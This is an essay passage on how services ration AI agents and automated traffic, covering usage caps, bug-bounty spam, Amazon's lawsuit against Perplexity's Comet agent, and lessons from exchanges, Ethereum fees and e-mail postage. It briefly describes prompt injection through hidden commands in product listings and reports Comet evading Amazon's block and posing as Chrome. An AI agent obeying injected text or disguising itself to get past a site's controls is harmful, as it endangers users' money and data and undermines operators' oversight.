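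The restrictions affected customers on the cheaper Pro plan most, and only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan would notice a real difference, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Location also mattered, because the restricted hours covered most of the working morning in New York but ended at 11 a.m. in San Francisco.

Users complained for days before Anthropic explained the change in a thread on X. TechRadar objected that the company had changed the rules after people signed up. Some of this anger was probably about the surprise rather than the rationing, which is a good argument for publishing peak prices in advance. We don't know whether the rule moved much work out of the morning. Even Anthropic would find that hard to measure, because the doubled off-peak allowances ended two days after the announcement.

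GitHub moved from caps to metered prices. Under the old plans for Copilot, its coding assistant, a quick question and an hour of work by an agent could each count as one request, so customers had a strong incentive to give agents long jobs. GitHub reported that long, parallel sessions regularly used far more computing than the plans were designed for, and that service would get worse for everyone without further action. It tightened usage limits and paused new sign-ups for its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans.

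Pausing sign-ups protects existing customers but excludes new ones, however much they need the service. A student who applied a day late could not get access, while an existing customer could still leave agents running overnight. GitHub acknowledged its users' frustration and said it needed to explain its limits better.

On 1 June 2026, GitHub moved all Copilot plans to billing based on the number of tokens used, as it had announced (GitHub, 2026). Each plan includes a monthly allowance, and customers on paid plans can buy more. An agent's long session now costs more than a short question, which should discourage sessions worth less than the computing they use. A token costs the same at any hour, however, so the pricing is not a congestion charge.

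If Copilot has become faster since June, the new prices could be the reason, but GitHub could also have added servers or switched to models that need less computing.

### Applications, bug reports and code

Some limits exist because human reviewers have limited time, which adding servers cannot fix. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies on scientists to review grant applications, and in July 2025 it announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each researcher. It said AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round. The cap took effect on 25 September 2025.

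NIH said that few researchers submitted more than six applications a year, so its cap of six can have only a small direct effect on the total. Suppose 990 researchers send two applications each and ten send 20 each, for a total of 2,180. The cap reduces the total to 2,040, or by about 6%. It prevents extreme cases but would not stop a general rise. If AI tools led all 1,000 researchers to apply six times, reviewers would receive 6,000 applications without anyone breaking the rule.

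NIH's cap on applications per researcher is hard to evade with extra accounts, because NIH knows who its applicants are and which institutions employ them. A research group could still get around it by putting different members' names on its applications. The cap is hardest on people who collaborate a lot, since an application with several lead researchers counts against each of them. Resubmissions also count, so a researcher who improves a rejected application has one fewer chance to propose something new.

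Any change in application numbers since then could have other causes. A government shutdown began six days after the cap took effect, and NIH had been cancelling grants and changing its funding policies throughout 2025. A fair test would compare researchers who used to submit more than six applications with those who submitted five or six, since the other changes affected both groups.

**Bug bounties** pay outsiders who find security flaws. The volunteers who maintain curl, a data-transfer program used in billions of devices, ran one until the end of January 2026. They had to read every submission. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reported that about 5% of that year's submissions were genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were worthless AI-generated text.

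A bounty attracts bad reports when reports cost almost nothing to write. A report with a 1% chance of earning $1,000 is worth $10 on average to the sender, even if it wastes hours of a volunteer's time. Ending the payments removes that incentive but also deprives honest researchers of income.

A refundable deposit would affect the two groups differently. Suppose each sender puts down $20 and loses it if the report is baseless. A sender with the same 1% chance of being right would expect to gain $10 in rewards and lose $19.80 in deposits, for a net loss of $9.80 per report. A careful researcher with an even chance of being right would still expect to gain $490. But the deposit might deter a beginner, or someone without a credit card, from reporting a real flaw.

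By April 2026, Stenberg said he was still flooded with reports, but good ones, many of them written with AI, had largely replaced the worthless ones. He was spending hours a day on them. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing, but AI models had also become much better at finding flaws. It is hard to say how much each contributed without a similar project that kept its bounty to compare. Filtering out bad reports would not have solved the later problem, because good reports take even longer to handle.

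For the same reason, some projects have restricted who can propose changes to their code. The drawing software tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close proposals from outsiders. Vouch, a tool released the following month, lets a project accept proposals only from people a trusted member has vouched for. Both measures save maintainers' time but disadvantage first-time contributors, who face the same suspicion as the newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

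### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Shopping sites have gone further and banned some agents, although congestion does not seem to be the main reason. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents make only about 0.4% of the world's online purchases. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a company that sells checks on shopping agents, recorded a 100-fold surge in traffic from them. That traffic could still be a small load, because it grew from almost nothing.

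The main legal test concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose built-in agent can shop for its user. Amazon put up a technical barrier against the agent on 19 August 2025. According to the complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the barrier. Amazon sued in November, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's store. The appeals court paused that order within days, according to Law360, and overturned it on 4 August.

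The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the agent sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's own browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon, so Perplexity had probably not violated the federal law against computer hacking. It added, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result might be different if the developer's servers contacted the shop directly. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service.

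The court left this ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. On 1 December, the trial judge dismissed part of it but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet settled whether a shop can require an agent to identify itself.

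### Must an agent identify itself?

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay out of password-protected areas, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Amazon sued Perplexity, its lawyer accused the company of persistently refusing to operate openly (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should be open about what they are and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

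Its strongest argument is about security. An agent that reads a web page can mistake text on the page for instructions from its user, so a criminal could hide commands in a product listing and make the agent buy something or reveal private data. A shop that knows which sessions involve agents can watch those sessions more closely.

Perplexity replied that an agent following a user's directions acts no differently from a person with a browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). It also questioned Amazon's motives, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). EFF, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity's view that users operate the tool. The appeals court found that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals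 Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Amazon particularly objects to Comet identifying itself as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that browsers have long imitated each other because websites give some of them worse service. For example, the label Chrome sends to websites includes names associated with Firefox and Safari. The essay also questions whether security explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browsers have serious flaws too and Amazon does not sue their makers.

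Perplexity had a practical reason to avoid a label, because Amazon would have used it to block Comet. Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Amazon had disallowed ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI gives its live-lookup agent, in its robots.txt.

A duty to identify agents would therefore work better if shops also had to give identified agents some access. A shop could still limit how often they visit or ask the buyer to confirm each order. Shopify already lets compatible agents fill in a checkout page and submit the order once the buyer approves. Amazon would object that a shop should be free to choose its partners, which seems fair for a small shop but less so for one that many sellers and customers can hardly avoid.

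Amazon also began blocking Meta's assistant Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Muse of not identifying itself and of apparently storing customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify welcomed Muse. Amazon has its own feature that buys from other brands' websites.

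### Customers caught by the bans

A shop that relies on its terms of service enforces them against the customer, who agreed to them and is often the easiest to punish. In October 2026, software engineer Alex Wennerberg was trying out Instinct when more than 20 listings appeared on his eBay account. eBay took this for a break-in, deleted the listings, reset his password and locked the account, according to Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026). If Instinct had identified itself and shown that it had his permission, eBay could have asked him to confirm the listings.

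eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that place orders without human review. There is a case for that rule. When Visa tested 22 AI models on shopping tasks, they failed about 43% of the time, and in more than half of those failures they bought something that did not match the request, according to Realtid. That means a wrong purchase in more than a fifth of all attempts.

The case for blocking agents that only browse is weaker. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a person who had used Muse for weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale on eBay, until the site blocked it. When reporters tried similar searches, Muse sometimes sent them to other websites that copied eBay's listings. The block left eBay with less control over what its customers saw and may have exposed them to less trustworthy sites.

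Websites also sometimes block agents they mean to allow. Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, but its checks for human visitors have interrupted Muse, which Walmart said was unintended. The property site Zillow has admitted that its defences sometimes stop agents it allows. Most users can finish the task themselves and lose only a few minutes. But someone who cannot easily read a screen or use a mouse may be unable to finish it, and a puzzle designed to be hard for software can be hard for them too. A confirmation sent to the user's phone, in a form that works with a screen reader, would exclude fewer of these customers.

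## What trading venues, blockchains and e-mail learned about automated users

Stock exchanges, blockchains and e-mail services had to cope with floods of automated requests long before anyone sent an AI agent to book a table. The programs were simple, and each made money for its owner, but together they strained systems that everyone shared. In 2000, American share markets produced about 5 million trades and price quotes a day. By late 2012 they could produce that many in a second at peak times, according to figures in Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*

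Trading programs belong to firms that the exchange knows by name and that count costs in fractions of a cent, but a personal AI agent works for someone who may never see what a request costs. The agent can also pass for a person, may run on the same model as thousands of its competitors, and can look for another way to complete a task when it is blocked, such as telephoning a restaurant if it can't book online.

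### Charging for orders that come to nothing

Fast trading firms send huge numbers of orders and cancel most of them within moments. The exchange has to buy enough computing power to process them all, and other traders help pay for it. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compare this to road congestion. Canada, Italy and Norway introduced charges for heavy order traffic in 2012.

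In April, Canada began charging traders for every message, including cancellations. Fewer than 4% of traders sent 82% of the messages. The charge turned out to be about $0.00022 per message, so a typical heavy user sending 250,000 messages a day owed about $55 daily. Messages nevertheless fell by about 30%. Malinova and colleagues think much of the drop was due to uncertainty, because each trader's bill depended on everyone else's traffic and nobody knew the price in advance.

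Trading also became more expensive. Many of the heavy users were market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and earn the difference, called the spread. A market maker has to change its offers whenever news arrives. If it offers shares at $10.01 and news makes them worth $10.05, it loses $40 to anyone who buys 1,000 before it reacts. When each update costs money, it updates less often and widens the spread to cover the extra risk.

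Researchers disagree about who paid for this. The 2013 study found that spreads rose by 9%, but that small investors who traded immediately did not pay significantly higher spreads. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, which appears to be a later version, puts the rise at 13%. It also reports that small investors paid 9% more and that costs rose by almost 29% for institutions trading immediately.

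*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) also found wider spreads, but it found that large institutional orders moved prices less than before. The follow-up, *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (2020), associates the charge with higher costs for small, uninformed trades and lower costs for large, well-informed ones. The two teams' results for institutions are hard to reconcile, although the teams measured different kinds of trade.

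Italy charged firms that sent more than 100 orders for each trade they completed. Each extra order cost 1 cent, rising to 2.5 cents above 1,000 orders per trade, but no firm paid more than €1,000 a day. This cap weakened the charge for the firms that sent the most orders. A firm that completed 2,000 trades in a day could send 200,000 orders free, pay €1,000 for the next 100,000, and send any further orders that day free.

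The average ratio still fell from between 30 and 200 orders per trade to 10 or fewer, and the fee raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, suspect that the few firms affected feared tougher action from the regulator. They found no change in spreads, but the value of shares on offer at the best prices fell by about 20%, and the price change around a typical trade grew by about 45%. The supply of shares on offer also fell across all exchanges combined, so traders had not simply moved from one exchange to another.

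These figures compare the two months before the fee with the two months after it. *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) studied the same market from 2011 to 2013 and found that an early drop in trading faded, with no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. This makes lasting damage less likely but does not rule it out, because the study used daily data and did not measure how many shares were on offer at each price.

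The Oslo exchange charged traders who placed more than 70 orders per trade, but did not count orders that stayed open for over a second or improved on the best price. Traders then placed fewer orders per trade, and Jørgensen and colleagues found spreads, depth and volatility largely unchanged. They attribute this stability to the exemptions, which spared the orders most useful to other traders. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the evidence comes from a single exchange that also shortened its trading day by an hour at about the same time.

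Such a charge is less risky for a booking site than for an exchange, because a market maker's updates help other people trade at good prices, whereas an agent that checks for a table 200 times an hour helps only its own user. But a seller's agent that keeps its prices and stock up to date is more like a market maker. A marketplace that charged it for each update would probably end up with stale listings.

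### The race to be first

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so tiny differences in speed decide who gets a bargain. When news makes a market maker's offer out of date, the market maker tries to cancel it while everyone else tries to buy at the old price. If the market maker is one of ten equally fast firms, it loses this race nine times in ten.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found these races in exchange records that include failed attempts. Each of the 100 largest London shares had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth very little, but they estimate the total at about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

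Much of that money pays for speed. In 2010 a company finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round-trip time for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable cost an estimated $300 million, and microwave links soon made it obsolete. As with constant checking, each firm had to keep up with the others, and none had an advantage once they were all faster.

A **frequent batch auction** would remove most of the reason for trading firms to compete on speed. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and carry them out together at a single price. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would benefit from its speed only if news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction, which is one time in 1,000. Firms that want the same outdated offer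 would also have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards what the shares are worth.

The main real-world test is a change in the opposite direction. On 23 March 2020, Taiwan's exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 Taiwanese shares with similar Korean ones. Market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose by 36.4%, and the spread that investors actually paid rose by 5.1%. Market makers' other costs and profits fell, which offset part of the damage overall and all of it for rarely traded shares.

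Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch. It reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled, that volatility fell by 18% and that investors saved money. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in continuous trading. Measured volatility fell by only about 5.5%, and the rest of the reported fall comes from assuming that volatility in Taiwan would otherwise have risen as much as it did in Hong Kong during the pandemic.

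The academic study is more convincing on costs, because it matched individual stocks and rechecked its results without the worst pandemic month. It found slightly fewer shares on offer at the best price. Citadel counted shares at five price levels, so both depth findings could be true.

The number of orders also rose by nearly 50% after the switch, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Future work plans of the TWSE* (2021), though a booming market probably contributed. Exchanges earn money from trading volume, which Indriawan and colleagues think helps explain why so few have adopted batch auctions. Failed requests, by contrast, cost a booking site money and bring in no revenue.

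Batching would therefore suit sites where agents race to book restaurant tables, and marketplaces where the first proposal has an unfair advantage. A stock auction can ignore how many orders a trader sends, because the trader must pay the market price for each one that is filled. But if a restaurant offers tables at a fixed price and draws lots among the requests in each batch, agents will stop competing on speed and users will open extra accounts to get more entries in the draw.

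### Halting a market before it runs away

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in minutes and then recovered most of the loss about as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated this "flash crash" and traced much of it to two kinds of simple program.

One program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for an investment firm. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The others, fast trading programs, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

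Each of these programs did what its owner wanted, but all this reselling counted as volume. If fast traders pass 10,000 contracts around in a minute, a program that sells 9% of volume sells 900 more, even though no new buyer has appeared. Economists still dispute how much of the crash this explains. It is still a good warning for agent designers, because testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

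A circuit breaker then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and later tightened the rules for halting the whole market. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index has triggered a 15-minute halt in American share trading, with further thresholds at 13% and 20%.

The main objection to circuit breakers is that traders who expect a halt will rush to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled this "magnet effect" in 1994. China seems to have experienced it in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The authorities suspended the rule that day,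 less than a week after it took effect.

American markets halted four times in March 2020 without reaching the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market, though its own members ran the rules it was judging. Chinese and American investors also differ, but the gap between thresholds probably mattered. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. In America, it took a further fall of six points to trigger a second halt, which would again last only 15 minutes.

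Agents could produce a stronger magnet effect than people do, since they can watch a published threshold continuously and may all react at the same level. Setting thresholds far from normal traffic would help, and so would restarting the way American exchanges do. They reopen a paused share with an auction, so nobody gains by being first. A booking site that came back online without a similar process would face the same rush again from the agents that had been waiting.

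### A fee that follows the load

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has run something close to an automatic congestion charge since August 2021. It processes transactions in blocks, now one every 12 seconds, and each block has a target size of half the maximum. Every transaction pays a **base fee** for each unit of computing it uses. After each block, the software resets the fee:

new fee = old fee × (1 + ⅛ × (use − target) / target)

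A full block uses twice the target, so it raises the fee by one eighth. An empty block lowers it by one eighth, and a block at the target leaves it unchanged. Ten full blocks in a row take two minutes and multiply the fee by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2.

The system destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the block's producer. Otherwise a producer could fill blocks with transactions to itself, get the fees back and push up the price for everyone else. Users can add a tip to have their transactions processed sooner.

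*Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that the EIP-1559 fee rule shortened waiting times and narrowed the differences between what users in the same block paid. The rule had little effect on the general level of fees, as the economist and computer scientist Tim Roughgarden had predicted, because a better pricing rule does not create more space in blocks. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2021) found that block sizes averaged close to the target during the rule's first month but swung erratically, because the fee was slow to adjust to sudden bursts of demand.

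That slowness matters for restaurant bookings. Suppose a site charged 1 cent per request, used Ethereum's rule and released its tables in a rush that lasted one minute. At the end of that minute, after five full blocks, the fee would still be under 2 cents. It would take 40 full blocks, or eight minutes, to reach a dollar, and the tables would be gone by then. If the site reset the fee every second, it would reach a dollar in 40 seconds.

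Even a fee that adjusts quickly cannot prevent a rush for something sold too cheaply. In April 2022, the company Yuga Labs sold 55,000 plots of virtual land on Ethereum at a fixed price and an announced time. Buyers spent more than $150 million on fees within hours, some of it on purchases that failed. Yuga Labs could have collected much of that money itself by auctioning the plots.

**Arbitrage bots** can profit when fees are very low, even if most of their attempts to trade fail. They look for a token that is cheaper on one exchange than on another, buy it and resell it. On cheap networks built on top of Ethereum, such as Base, a bot can pay for a transaction without first checking for a profit. The transaction runs a small program that checks current prices and trades only if there is a gain. If a failed attempt costs a tenth of a cent and one attempt in 500 earns a dollar, each attempt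 brings in a fifth of a cent on average, which is more than it costs, so the owner should keep sending them.

Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, found that in early 2025 these speculative attempts used more than half of the computing on Base and on Optimism, a similar network, but accounted for less than a quarter of the fees. On Arbitrum, a third network, they used only 7% of the computing. Flashbots, a company that builds trading infrastructure for Ethereum, reported in June 2025 that bots had absorbed almost all the capacity Base had added over the previous winter. Extra capacity keeps fees low, which makes even less promising attempts worthwhile.

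This bot traffic harms others because the networks' fees don't cover some of the costs it imposes, such as the storage and processing that everyone who keeps a full copy of the ledger has to provide.

In April 2025, Arbitrum began auctioning the right to use an express lane for faster transactions, one minute at a time, hoping that bots would bid for priority instead of flooding the network. Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, found that two bidders won more than 90% of the auctions. About 22% of the express-lane transactions still failed, which they take as a sign that the auction did not effectively reduce spam. A booking site that sold early access to its tables might likewise end up selling most of it to a couple of resellers.

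### Postage for e-mail

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed computational postage in 1992, in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle before sending a message, as a browser now does for Anubis. The puzzle would depend on the message, the recipient and the date, so a solution could not be reused. Friends could exempt each other. If each puzzle took ten seconds, somebody who sent 30 messages a day would hardly notice, but a single computer could send at most 8,640.

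Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton tested the idea in 2004, in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work*. They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to limit spammers who used hijacked computers. They compared both results with the sending records of a large internet provider. A puzzle hard enough to stop the spammers would also have prevented a significant number of honest customers from sending their usual mail.

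In an example with invented numbers, a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers could send 86 million messages a day even if each message took a ten-second puzzle to send. Cutting that to 1 million would require puzzles that take more than 14 minutes, which would limit every computer to 100 messages a day. A club with 5,000 members and one computer would then need 50 days to send out a newsletter.

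Liu and Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that puzzles could be easy for senders with a good record and hard for everyone else. This helps established senders, but it brings back the problem of newcomers, who have no record and would face the hard puzzles.

Laurie and Clayton's objection applies to only some uses of agents. It is weak for constant checking if users pay in money, because a small fee soon adds up for an agent that checks hundreds of times an hour. A thief could drain a stolen wallet, but its owner is more likely to notice missing money than a slow computer.

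The objection is much stronger for job applications. Suppose a good applicant has a 1% chance of getting a job that is worth an extra $5,000, so each application is worth $50. An agent that applies for everything has a 0.1% chance, so each of its applications is worth $5, and only a charge above $5 would stop it. An honest applicant who needs to apply for 40 jobs, and who may be unemployed, would have to pay more than $200. The charge would deter the $5 applications and leave the $50 ones worth making, but it would still exclude people who cannot find the money.

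### Which rules need known members or a single gateway

A simple charge per use is the easiest method to apply to agents. Ethereum can charge users without identifying them, because extra accounts do not make requests cheaper. A website can charge for requests in the same way. It has to adjust the price faster than demand builds, avoid an Italian-style cap that makes further requests free, and ensure that the money does not go to anyone who could gain by faking demand.

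Order-to-trade limits depend much more on membership. The exchange could add up each Italian firm's orders, and the regulator knew which firms to deter. A ratio also makes little sense for one diner, who may check 500 times and get no table. A ratio would work better for an agent's developer. If a developer's agents made 3,000 bookings last month, a site could allow them 300,000 free checks and charge the developer for the rest. This would give a company like Instinct's a reason to make its agents check less often, if the site could recognise them.

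Batch auctions and halts work only if whoever imposes them controls every place that takes requests. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while rival exchanges carried on, so orders could go elsewhere. The pauses that regulators introduced afterwards apply to every exchange. A restaurant that sells all its tables through one site can batch or pause requests without anyone else's agreement. If it uses three sites, agents will race on any site that doesn't batch or pause requests.

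E-mail came to rely on filters and a few very large providers rather than a general charge for sending messages. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove which domain the messages come from, offer easy unsubscribing and keep complaints low. Google reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65% that year. Senders complied because they needed to reach Gmail's users. Few websites have that much power over agents, but a company that protects millions of websites might.
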